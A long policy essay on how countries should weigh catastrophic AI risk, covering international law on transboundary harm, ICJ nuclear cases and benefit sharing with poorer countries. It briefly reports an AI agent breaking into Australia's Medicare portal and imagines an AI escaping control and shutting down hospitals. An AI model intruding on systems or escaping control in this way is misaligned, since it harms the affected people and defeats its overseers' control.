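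Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, objected that treating safety policy as a joint decision by all humanity meant "assuming away approximately all of the problem". By that reasoning, he wrote, the world would have no nuclear weapons. Even the largest countries are a small fraction of the world, and politicians care more about their time in office than about what happens to the whole country. Another participant agreed that countries neglect both foreigners and the future, but thought the neglect of the future was much greater. This person guessed that the United States would be willing to pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce the risk if it cared about foreigners as much as about Americans, and many times more than that if it cared equally about all future Americans.

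The tenfold figure was only an impression, but it is about the right size. A country that starts counting everyone multiplies the benefit of safety by 1/s, where s is its share of the world's population or income. Americans are about 4% of the world's people and have about a quarter of the world's income, so their multiple is 25 by population and four by income.

Shulman replied that caring about the distant future can also make people more dangerous. A government that wants its religion or political system to last forever has more reason to fight for control, and he recalled that some scientists wanted a preventive war while only the United States had nuclear weapons. He thought governments that bargained well for people alive today would get almost all of the available safety. Shulman and Thornley later developed that thought in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*,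 arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending, and that a democratic government can't rest its policy on the far future because the same argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people living now.

The participant who stressed the future is probably right about the arithmetic. Even in Jones's model, caring about a single future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. But Shulman's point is more useful for the dispute between countries. A government that cared about Americans in a thousand years, and about no foreigners, would be so careful that Norwegians would be safe too, but no government makes policy that way. Some governments have counted foreigners' losses, as American officials did for years when they calculated the social cost of carbon.

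### Objections to the planner

Comparing countries' choices with a global planner's shows how much they could gain from an agreement, even though no planner exists and hardly anyone wants to appoint one. Shulman had good reason to object to using the planner as a forecast, but the objection is weaker against using it as a standard of comparison. In the earlier example, the developer country has 40% of the gain and 5% of the loss, and the probability of catastrophe is 20%. Going ahead makes the developer 23 units better off on average and the other countries together 123 units worse off. Both sides would therefore be better off if the other countries paid the developer 50 units to stop. That bargain doesn't require a planner, but paying someone not to endanger you is a lot like paying a ransom, and each country would prefer the others to pay.

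In a 2019 comment on Aschenbrenner's post, Philip Trammell, who supervised Aschenbrenner's paper, suggested that somebody compare the global optimum with what happens when each country chooses its own safety spending. Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner have done this. Until somebody does, we have only rough estimates of the gap, like the ones above.

The other common objection is that the probabilities are guesses. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticises using expected values to make decisions under this much uncertainty. This is a fair worry. Growiec and Prettner build their probability of doom from four steps: the AI arrives, it takes control, its goals are wrong from the start, or they go wrong later and it fails to correct them. If each step has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is 19%. If the AI's arrival has a 20% chance and each of the other steps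 has a 10% chance, it is 0.38%. They present these numbers only as illustrations. A planner with a limit of 10% would stop in the first case and go ahead in the second, and no evidence available today could settle which estimate is right.

Estimates of the risk p are guesswork, but the ratio g/s does not depend on p. A country with 60% of the gain and 10% of the loss has a limit six times too high whether the true risk is one in five or one in a thousand. An estimate of p is needed to tell whether the planner and the country disagree about going ahead, because they disagree only when the risk falls between their limits. A government that refuses to guess but lets development continue is still acting as if the risk were below its limit.

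A more serious difficulty would remain even if everyone knew the probability. If the risk is 9%, a planner with a limit of 10% goes ahead. The country in the table with a limit of 2% then faces more than four times the risk it would accept, mostly for other people's benefit. The planner has counted that country's losses in full and decided that the gains elsewhere outweigh them, but has not asked its people.

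## The case that exposed countries have a right to be heard

The view that exposed countries have a right to be heard implies that the country that would have stopped at 2% has a complaint even if the planner's calculations are correct. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even when the operation was worth the risk. A patient can also refuse, but if every exposed country could refuse, any one of nearly two hundred governments could stop AI for everybody. The more plausible versions of the view therefore require only a warning, the relevant information, a hearing and an answer.

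### Who has a claim to a say

Political theorists call the underlying idea the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Dahl, who discussed it in *After the Revolution?* (1970), thought it was probably the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but less convincing than it looks. Its weakness is that almost every decision affects almost everyone. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, Ghana may have to pay more to borrow, but few people think Ghanaians should therefore vote on American interest rates.

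Goodin, who had defended special duties to fellow citizens, examined the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends on who takes part, so the actual effects can't determine who gets a vote. He argued that the principle therefore has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. Since no such electorate is in prospect, he suggested that states could limit what they do to outsiders or compensate them. Nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction, so only limits could address that risk.

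Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of a woman whom four men want to marry. Her choice may matter enormously to all four, but they don't get a vote, because the choice is hers. But Nozick set aside acts that violate other people's rights. Unlike a rejected suitor, someone who dies in an AI catastrophe loses something that nobody else was entitled to take. So the example is a good reason not to give Ghanaians a say in the Federal Reserve's decisions, but it does little to answer a Ghanaian's complaint about a risk of death.

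Carol Gould's *Globalizing Democracy and Human Rights* (2004) proposes a narrower principle, that distant people should have some input into decisions that affect their basic human rights, though not necessarily an equal vote. This excludes most of the absurd cases. It still covers some ordinary hazards, such as nuclear power stations near a border. But neighbours do expect a hearing about those, and a 1991 treaty, mostly among European countries, gives them one.

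Gould's version fits AI well, but it doesn't always favour caution. Restraint affects people too. If Norway's objections delayed a malaria vaccine by two years, families in Niger would have as good a claim to be heard as the Norwegians had. The principle tells a developer country to listen to both and doesn't tell it which to follow. Nor does a hearing for governments guarantee one for their people, many of whom can't vote their rulers out. (How to give weight to what outsiders want is a separate problem of design.)

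### What the law requires before anyone is hurt

Governments have argued about dangers from across the border for a century, mostly over pollution. Those disputes led to the *no-harm rule* in international law, which requires states to use due diligence to prevent activities on their territory from causing significant harm to other states. Due diligence means making a proper effort, so a state that has done this does not break the rule if harm happens anyway.

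The argument usually starts with a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration. The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, and in 1941 it set limits on the smelter's emissions. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion quotes the tribunal's principle that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another, if the consequences are serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The award bound only the two governments, and its principle covers only injuries that a state can already prove. That limit is tolerable for crop damage, because farmers can be compensated afterwards, but it would make the principle useless against extinction.

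*Corfu Channel* (1949), the first contested case at the International Court of Justice, came closer to recognizing a duty about risk. Two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the court held it responsible because it must have known about them and had warned no one. Because the case concerned explosives rather than pollution, it helps the argument for extending the no-harm rule to AI.

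The fullest account of what states owe each other before any harm occurs comes from the International Law Commission (2001), a group of jurists whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. Its 19 articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, and they count "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as such a risk. A government can't excuse itself by saying that the operator underestimated the danger, because the test is what a properly informed observer would have seen.

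If the United States applied the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) to a new frontier model, the developer would need the government's permission first, and the government would have to base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. If the assessment showed a significant risk, the government would notify the countries at risk, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. Any of those countries could then ask for consultations, in which the governments would weigh the danger against the model's benefits to Americans. They would also consider whether safer alternatives existed and how strictly the country at risk regulated its own AI, so a government that had not regulated its own AI companies would have a weaker case.

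If the talks failed, Washington could go ahead as long as it took the other countries' interests into account. The commission's commentary states explicitly that they have no veto. In the earlier example, the country with a limit of 2% could still face a 9% risk, but it would have seen the evidence and made its case. A country that had received no notice could demand one by sending documented grounds for concern. If Washington refused and the country was not satisfied, the two would have to consult. During the consultations, Washington would have to reduce the risk if asked and, where appropriate, suspend the work "for a reasonable period".

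A large exception in the procedure lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, which could cover most of what an outside country would want to know about a frontier model. The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the commission's work on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly "took note" of them. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. But the court has since held parts of the procedure to be binding custom, at least for the environment. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay, it required states to assess cross-border risks. In a 2015 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it added a duty to notify and consult if the assessment confirms the risk.

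The commission also limited its articles to harm with "physical consequences", mainly to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy. Under its commentary, the articles cover an accidental explosion at a weapons depot but not a later decision to fire the weapons. An AI system that escaped control and shut down foreign hospitals would resemble the explosion, if a court accepted that running software is a physical activity. A terrorist's use of a model to design a pathogen would be more like the decision to fire the weapons. So the articles may cover loss of control but not misuse or war.

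### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an opinion, requested by the General Assembly, on what states must do about climate change. In its unanimous opinion, the court found that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the opinion as not binding but authoritative. In late May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution to put the opinion into effect, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*.

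Although the advisory opinion is not binding, the customary rule it describes binds every state. The opinion is much clearer than the Trail award about when the duty to prevent harm applies. It applies before anyone has been hurt, as long as there is a risk of significant harm later, and the more probable and serious the possible harm, the more a state must do. A state must pass laws and enforce them against private as well as public operators. It must also look for the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, and it may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. The court applied the duty to a danger that all countries create together and all of them suffer, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as fumes crossing a border.

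The court was describing a duty to protect the environment, though much of what it said could also apply to AI. It is unclear whether that duty would cover a catastrophe that killed people but left the environment unharmed. The court also set a "stringent" standard because the reports of the UN's climate panel have put the danger beyond dispute. No evidence has done the same for the danger from AI. In the 2022 forecasting exercise, specialists and superforecasters differed about eightfold on the chance of extinction. A court might therefore find it easier to order a government to investigate the risk, for example by testing models, than to order it to stop their development.

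### Taking nuclear powers to court

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for AI than smelters are, because a few states created a danger for everyone and regarded the weapons as essential to their security. Other countries have twice taken nuclear powers to the International Court of Justice.

France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above French Polynesia in 1966. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973 over the radioactive fallout. Australia argued in part that fallout on its soil, without its consent, took away its right to decide whether its people would be exposed to radiation, which is almost exactly the moral argument above. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. In June 1973 the court voted eight to six to order France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia while the case continued,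 and it made a similar order for New Zealand. France went on testing that summer and the next.

In 1974 the French government announced that its future tests would be underground. The court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France, so Australia and New Zealand had what they wanted and there was nothing left to decide. It never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the court refused because it had been about atmospheric tests. The lawsuit was still not a complete failure. France moved its tests underground under pressure from the case, Pacific governments and public protest, though nobody can say how much the case contributed.

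In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. It asked the court to rule that they had broken a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The other six, including the United States and China, didn't consent, so the cases against them never began. In October 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three, ruling that no legal "dispute" had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. The majority reasoned that the three governments could not have known that the Marshall Islands was accusing them of breaking the law. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

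A government can easily avoid that ground for dismissal by stating its accusation in a diplomatic note before it sues. The lack of consent is much harder to overcome. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Unless a particular treaty sends a dispute to the court, neither country has to answer a case there about AI.

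### Whether states must already regulate catastrophic AI risk

Three legal scholars in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), think the duty exists anyway. The precautionary principle forbids governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they argue that it is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment. They then apply it through the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as not to kill them. The UN Human Rights Committee has held that a state can violate this right even if nobody dies. The scholars conclude that together these rules oblige a state to assess the danger from AI and to license and supervise the companies that build it.

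They also answer the objection that AI's benefits are certain and its dangers speculative. Cass Sunstein, probably the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments choose the cheapest effective protection. Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that their systems are safe, since developers hold most of the information. A dissenting judge argued for shifting the burden of proof in the New Zealand case of 1995, but Druzin and colleagues concede that the idea does not yet have enough international support.

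The first step is open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and some scholars confine it to the environment. The 2025 climate opinion, published after the article, supports it only partly, because the court treated precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires, "where applicable", within a duty about environmental harm. The argument is stronger on probability, because the International Law Commission had already treated a small chance of disaster as a risk that counts.

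The right to life gives exposed countries less support than it seems to. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee about rising seas, to show that a threat need not be imminent. The islanders won on other grounds, but the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because the 10 to 15 years before the islands might become uninhabitable left Australia time to act. The United States could likewise argue that it has time to act on AI, though less convincingly if superintelligence is three to five years away.

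The developers are private companies, but this is a minor obstacle because human rights law obliges states to control companies, even though it doesn't bind companies directly. The smelter at Trail was also private. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted that it had regulated the industry too loosely.

Attribution, the question of whose act it was, is also less of a problem than people often assume. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that when a state's own organ deploys a system, the system's conduct is attributed to the state, even if the system acted autonomously. A private company's conduct usually isn't attributed to the state, but under the no-harm rule the wrong is the government's own failure to supervise, so nobody has to show that OpenAI acted for the United States. According to Just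 Security, an online forum on law and national security, states arguably already owe this kind of care over AI agents developed on their territory, including when an agent malfunctions.

The worst problems are jurisdiction and enforcement. Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights law partly because it has tribunals that can hear complaints, but those tribunals have little power over the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but hasn't accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the treaty's committee, and denies that the treaty protects people outside American territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which takes a broad view of cross-border harm, cannot try cases against the United States. The European Court of Human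 Rights has no jurisdiction over either country, and in 2024 it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over their emissions.

Even a judgment would be hard to enforce. The UN Security Council can act against a state that ignores the International Court of Justice, but both developer countries have a veto there. The United States used its veto in 1986, after losing a case to Nicaragua. An advisory opinion is easier to get, because the General Assembly can request one by a vote that no single country can block. The court would then state the law on AI, but its opinion would not be binding.

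No state appears to have brought or threatened an international claim over catastrophic AI risk. Australia had the most obvious occasion to do so after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, but it mainly responded by calling the company before a parliamentary committee and planning a law of its own. The breach did too little damage to make a good test case, but the delay in reporting it is more relevant. The International Law Commission's articles would oblige the state where a dangerous activity takes place to notify affected countries of an emergency "without delay", and Australia waited 83 days to hear of the breach from a company. However, that duty falls on governments, and a government can pass on a warning only if its own companies have to report such incidents to it.

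## The case for sharing the gains before limiting development

Many of the governments with a claim to be warned about dangerous AI have first asked for a share of its benefits. Ministers from lower-income countries complain more that their people will miss out on these benefits than that AI might kill them, and they regard the exclusion as the more immediate injustice. On this view, poverty kills people now and a catastrophe may never happen, so countries that have the technology should share it before they ask others to support limits on it.

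### What lower-income governments ask for

The Group of 77 and China negotiates at the UN for more than 130 developing countries. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay's delegation read out in Geneva in July 2026, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asks for money, infrastructure and lasting help with skills. In May the G77 had been blunter, arguing that talks on accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful if accompanied by" efforts to close the technological divide. The G77 was asking for both together, and few governments explicitly insist that sharing come first. China's position in the group is also awkward because, as a country that develops AI, it may be more comfortable discussing access than its own companies.

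The South Centre is a think tank that belongs to developing countries' governments. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for compulsory technology transfer and a Global Fund on AI, whereas the G77 asks only for voluntary finance. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, endorsed by its member governments in 2024, also treats AI mainly as a means of development, though it covers risks too. In Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, an expert who works with the Union on AI, compares the present with colonial times, when outsiders controlled Africa's resources, its knowledge and the terms of exchange.

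At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five in 2022 (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from governments that want more AI and agree on little else. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any regulation of AI in advance. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India defended each country's right to develop its own models, and Barbados wanted every state to help shape the rules. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo brought up their minerals, which give them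 bargaining power.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, condemned the technology companies' "race with no ethical boundaries" and called for regulation, according to People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Malaysia already has plenty of foreign investment in computing, but its foreign minister complained that poorer countries were becoming "a destination for data centres" while others made the decisions, according to Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*. So an offer that persuaded Pakistan might not persuade Argentina, and Brazil seems to want regulation whether or not anybody pays for it.

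The document endorsed by the most governments is also the vaguest. In February 2026 the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, the first in its series held in a developing country, ended with a declaration that all humanity should share AI's benefits. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counts 91 countries and organisations that endorsed it. The United States and China could both sign because it required nothing of them. Every scheme in the declaration is voluntary, including a charter on spreading basic AI resources, and none comes with money. The declaration also doesn't mention catastrophe, although governments at the first summit, in Britain in 2023, had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

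### Whether limits would deepen exclusion

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and about 590 million still will in 2030 at the present pace, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). Limiting AI development to make 2040 safer does nothing for a family that loses a child to malaria this year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said that a third of humanity is offline and that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of AI investment (Global Issues, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, 2026). Limiting development first also raises a fairness objection, because a rule that held every country's computing capacity at today's level would make the American and Chinese lead permanent.

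But if American and Chinese companies stopped training stronger models, Nigerian hospitals could still use the existing ones. At the UN, ministers asked mostly for connectivity, skills, finance and processors. A slowdown would not reduce access to any of these unless governments enforced it by restricting chip exports. Countries would, however, go without whatever only stronger models can provide, such as some new medicines.

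Nobody knows how much poor countries would lose if AI development were limited. The World Bank has said that AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix their electricity, connectivity and skills, while the International Monetary Fund estimates that it could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)). If the World Bank is right, a two-year delay would be a disaster for Africa. On the IMF's figure, the same delay would leave the region's output less than 1% lower. The argument for sharing the gains before limiting development is therefore much stronger if the World Bank is right.

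### Four ways of sharing

Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources that go into AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money AI earns. It helps to split the resources into computing capacity and know-how, because different people would pay for each.

| Form | Who pays | What the recipient gets | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The developer, or a government that buys access | Use of a model, usually for as long as the developer allows it | Some free schemes, and free models for anyone with the hardware to run them |
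| Computing capacity | Donor governments, development banks or technology companies | Processors, or time on them | Scattered partnerships |
| Technology transfer | Developers, who give up secrets and fees, and governments that fund training | The ability to build and adapt models | Voluntary training and cooperation |
| Windfall profits | Shareholders or taxpayers in developer countries | Money to spend on anything | Proposals |

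El Salvador has one of the larger access schemes. According to the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), its vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that Elon Musk's company xAI provides a free AI tutor for every pupil in the country's public schools. He also recalled that the government had earlier given laptops to pupils in mountainous areas with poor connections, who used them to play solitaire. Even a well-connected school depends on xAI's willingness to keep providing the tutor and on the US government's willingness to allow it, as the American export order to Anthropic in June showed. Models with published weights avoid that dependence, provided the recipient can afford the hardware.

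Offers of computing capacity are small or still taking shape. In October the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, signed a partnership on African AI that prioritizes computing (Whitehead 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). South Korea has promised a "global AI hub" that would involve development banks. China has been the most active in building an institution for technology transfer. Its World AI Cooperation Organization started in July with 29 signatories (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Recipients also need people who can use what they get. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found in 2025 that only six of the least developed countries had a national AI strategy.

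*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is the best-known plan for sharing profits. A company would promise now to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, it would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company with an annual profit of $600 billion would owe about $5 billion, or 60 cents for each person alive. With a profit of $6 trillion, it would owe nearly $1 trillion, or about $120 per person. Making the promise costs a company little because it would owe almost nothing unless it became larger than any company in history.

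Even so, no leading developer appears to have made it. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns and reserve the excess for its nonprofit parent, but when it restructured in October 2025, it dropped the caps and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company instead. The nonprofit may spend that wealth abroad, but no foreign government can require it to. The Global Fund on AI was still a proposal in September 2026, when the Congolese prime minister backed a fund of this kind at the UN.

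### Whether sharing makes limits easier to agree

Countries that develop AI might share the gains for their own safety. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to AI's benefits to compliance with safety rules, so that other countries gain by supporting limits. Similar bargains have worked before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. China and India joined the treaty protecting the ozone layer only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to cover poorer countries' extra costs.

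In both cases, though, some of the recipients could have done the damage themselves. Most outside countries can't build frontier AI, so their promise not to build it is worth little. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that some of these countries matter more than people assume. Countries such as India could host the computers used to train dangerous models, and local programmers could modify published models in dangerous ways. Coalitions of developing countries have also shaped international rules on climate change and drug patents. If these governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to their development, they may oppose limits on it, and Nigeria's speech in September suggests that some already do.

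Safety gives Washington a decent reason to share with India or Malaysia, but a poor one to share with Niger, which has few data centres and a single vote at the UN, although Nigeriens need the help more. Someone who wants sharing because exclusion is unjust should therefore be wary of basing the case on safety.

Sharing can also increase the danger. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Published model weights carry a similar risk, since users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can watch for misuse and revoke access. Technology transfer could create new competitors in a race that is already hard to slow, although a rival who expects a share of the gains may have less reason to neglect safety. Sharing money spreads almost no dangerous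 capability, so it is the safest option, but it does the least for governments that want to build and control AI themselves.

Conditions on access reduce the danger, but a government that can cut off a country for breaking safety rules can also cut it off over a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues count such coercion among their five objections to sharing, and it is close to what Dar meant by gatekeeping. An international body that decided when a country had broken the rules would help, but the Trump administration rejects international control of AI.

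### Whether developers would keep their promises

The distribution of Covid-19 vaccines is a discouraging precedent. In 2020 governments and health organisations set up Covax to divide doses fairly between rich and poor countries. Rich countries then signed their own contracts with manufacturers, and India, a major supplier, restricted exports in March 2021 as its own epidemic worsened. Covax delivered fewer than half of the two billion doses it had planned for 2021.

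None of those governments had a decisive advantage over the others. A country whose AI gave it unchallengeable military power could keep all the gains without fearing any court or rival. A company could then keep its promise to share windfall profits only as far as its government allowed. Foreign public funds could instead hold shares in the developers and sell them before any country gained such a lead, but that country's government could cancel any shares they still held. Recipients can rely only on what they already have, which is a good argument for sharing early.

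### Paying before or after a catastrophe

Even a developer that keeps every promise can't compensate people after human extinction, but it can pay them for the risk beforehand, much as a mining company pays miners extra because they may die underground.

The earlier invented example, in which the world gains 100 units from AI or loses 900, shows when such payments could work. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 8%. An outside country with 0.5% of the gain and 1% of the loss expects to gain 0.46 units and lose 0.72, so it would rather development stopped. An advance payment of 0.26 units would cover the difference. The developer country expects to gain 33 units overall, so it can easily afford this. If it promises to pay only when development succeeds, it has to offer slightly more, about 0.28 units, and outsiders have to trust it to pay. But if the probability of catastrophe is 20%,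 the world as a whole expects to gain 80 units and lose 180. No division of the gains can then make every country better off, so sharing can't replace a limit.

An advance payment also has to be useful soon. Cash or medicine helps at once, but a university that takes 20 years to produce benefits is poor compensation for a catastrophe that might come in five. This is a problem for the G77, which mostly wants help with institutions and skills. And unlike miners, who can turn the job down, an outside country can't avoid the risk by refusing the money. Paying it therefore does not settle whether anyone had the right to impose the risk.

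Compensation after a disaster is possible if people survive and someone can still make the developer pay. A cyberattack that blacked out Lagos for a month would meet both conditions. A permanent loss of human control over AI might leave billions of people alive but leave no court or government able to order compensation.

States have occasionally paid for accidents of this kind. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. But after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the Soviet Union, which had not joined any treaty on nuclear liability, paid foreign countries nothing.

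A company that caused one of the largest survivable disasters would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, so it has too little financial reason to prevent one. Ten million deaths, at even $1 million each, come to $10 trillion, roughly a third of America's annual GDP. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk, while the company can still pay. For the Medicare breach, OpenAI could owe much more than the cost of securing a statistics portal, but only if Australia could show that the same failure might have led to a catastrophe.

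## How much of the gain crosses borders

If AI's gains spread around the world by themselves, outside countries have less need for sharing schemes, and developer countries have less reason to run risks that others would refuse. In the invented examples above, a developer country received 40% or 60% of the gain and an outside country received 0.5% or 2%. The real shares depend on what the gain consists of. Profits go to shareholders and, through taxes, to governments. Cheaper services benefit whoever buys them, and a new drug can eventually reach everyone. Military power hardly spreads at all, because it benefits one country at its rivals' expense.

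### Who keeps the value of an invention

Inventors have usually kept very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits. If innovators had kept most of their cost savings, profits would have jumped whenever productivity grew quickly, but they hardly did. He estimated that innovators initially kept around 7% of the value, and that competition eroded about a fifth of the extra profit each year.

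That estimate divides the value between companies and their customers, not between countries, and most of the customers were American. But foreign customers also keep the value they get beyond what they pay. If a German factory pays an American company $1 million for a model that saves it $10 million, Germany keeps $9 million.

AI companies do seem to face this kind of competition. The IMF workshop report *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the price of using certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99%. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also publish the weights of strong models, so a firm in Nairobi can run one without paying the developer.

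An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that a model creates little economic value until someone combines it with factories, physical labour, expert know-how, suppliers and trusted brands. Most of these are outside the United States, so most of the surplus should arise there too. This argument holds only if AI companies compete hard enough to leave most of the surplus to their customers, and if foreign customers keep their access to the best models. It also applies much better to Germany or Japan, which have plenty of factories and engineers, than to Niger, which has few of either.

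Profits are less widely spread, though some foreigners gain a lot from them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns roughly 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, about 20 times Norwegians' share of the world's population. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands earn large profits from chips or from the machines that make them. Few poor countries own anything comparable. Governments can also tax what foreign technology companies earn from local users, but Canada dropped such a tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

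### Wages and outsourced work

Workers gain when AI helps them do their jobs and lose when it replaces them. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) cites a study in which customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15% more productive with an AI assistant. Their employer would then need 13% fewer agents to handle the same number of calls. Outsourcing brings in around 8% of Philippine GDP, and many of the clients are American companies, which could keep much of the saving. An AI system that handled the whole call would leave the Philippines with almost nothing from that business.

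AI could affect a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries. According to the World Bank, the share is about 60% in advanced economies, 40% in developing ones and 26% in low-income countries. A farmer in Niger therefore has less to gain from AI at work and less to lose directly.

The IMF workshop considered a more drastic case, in which AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the participants, about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff, expected robots to bring manufacturing and services back to rich countries. That would close the route that South Korea and China took out of poverty. Capital would leave countries poorly prepared for AI. Migration from poor to rich countries would probably fall, and with it the money that migrants send home, which is worth far more to developing countries than foreign aid. These were judgements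 made at a two-day workshop, and nobody modelled the size of the losses.

### Medicine and military power

Medical advances could benefit poor countries most. Africa has less than a fifth of the world's people but about 95% of the roughly 600,000 malaria deaths worldwide each year, so Africans would get nearly all the benefit of ending the disease. This is the best reason to doubt that outside countries would get only a small share of the gain, especially if longer lives are worth more than extra consumption, as they can be in Jones's 2024 model.

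However, new drugs can take a long time to reach poorer countries. Effective combinations of HIV drugs appeared in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350, but by the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, out of more than four million who needed it. Tens of millions of people take these drugs today, but only after years of campaigning and billions of dollars in aid. People also die of malaria although cheap bed nets and drugs already exist, so deaths from disease are not always due to a missing discovery.

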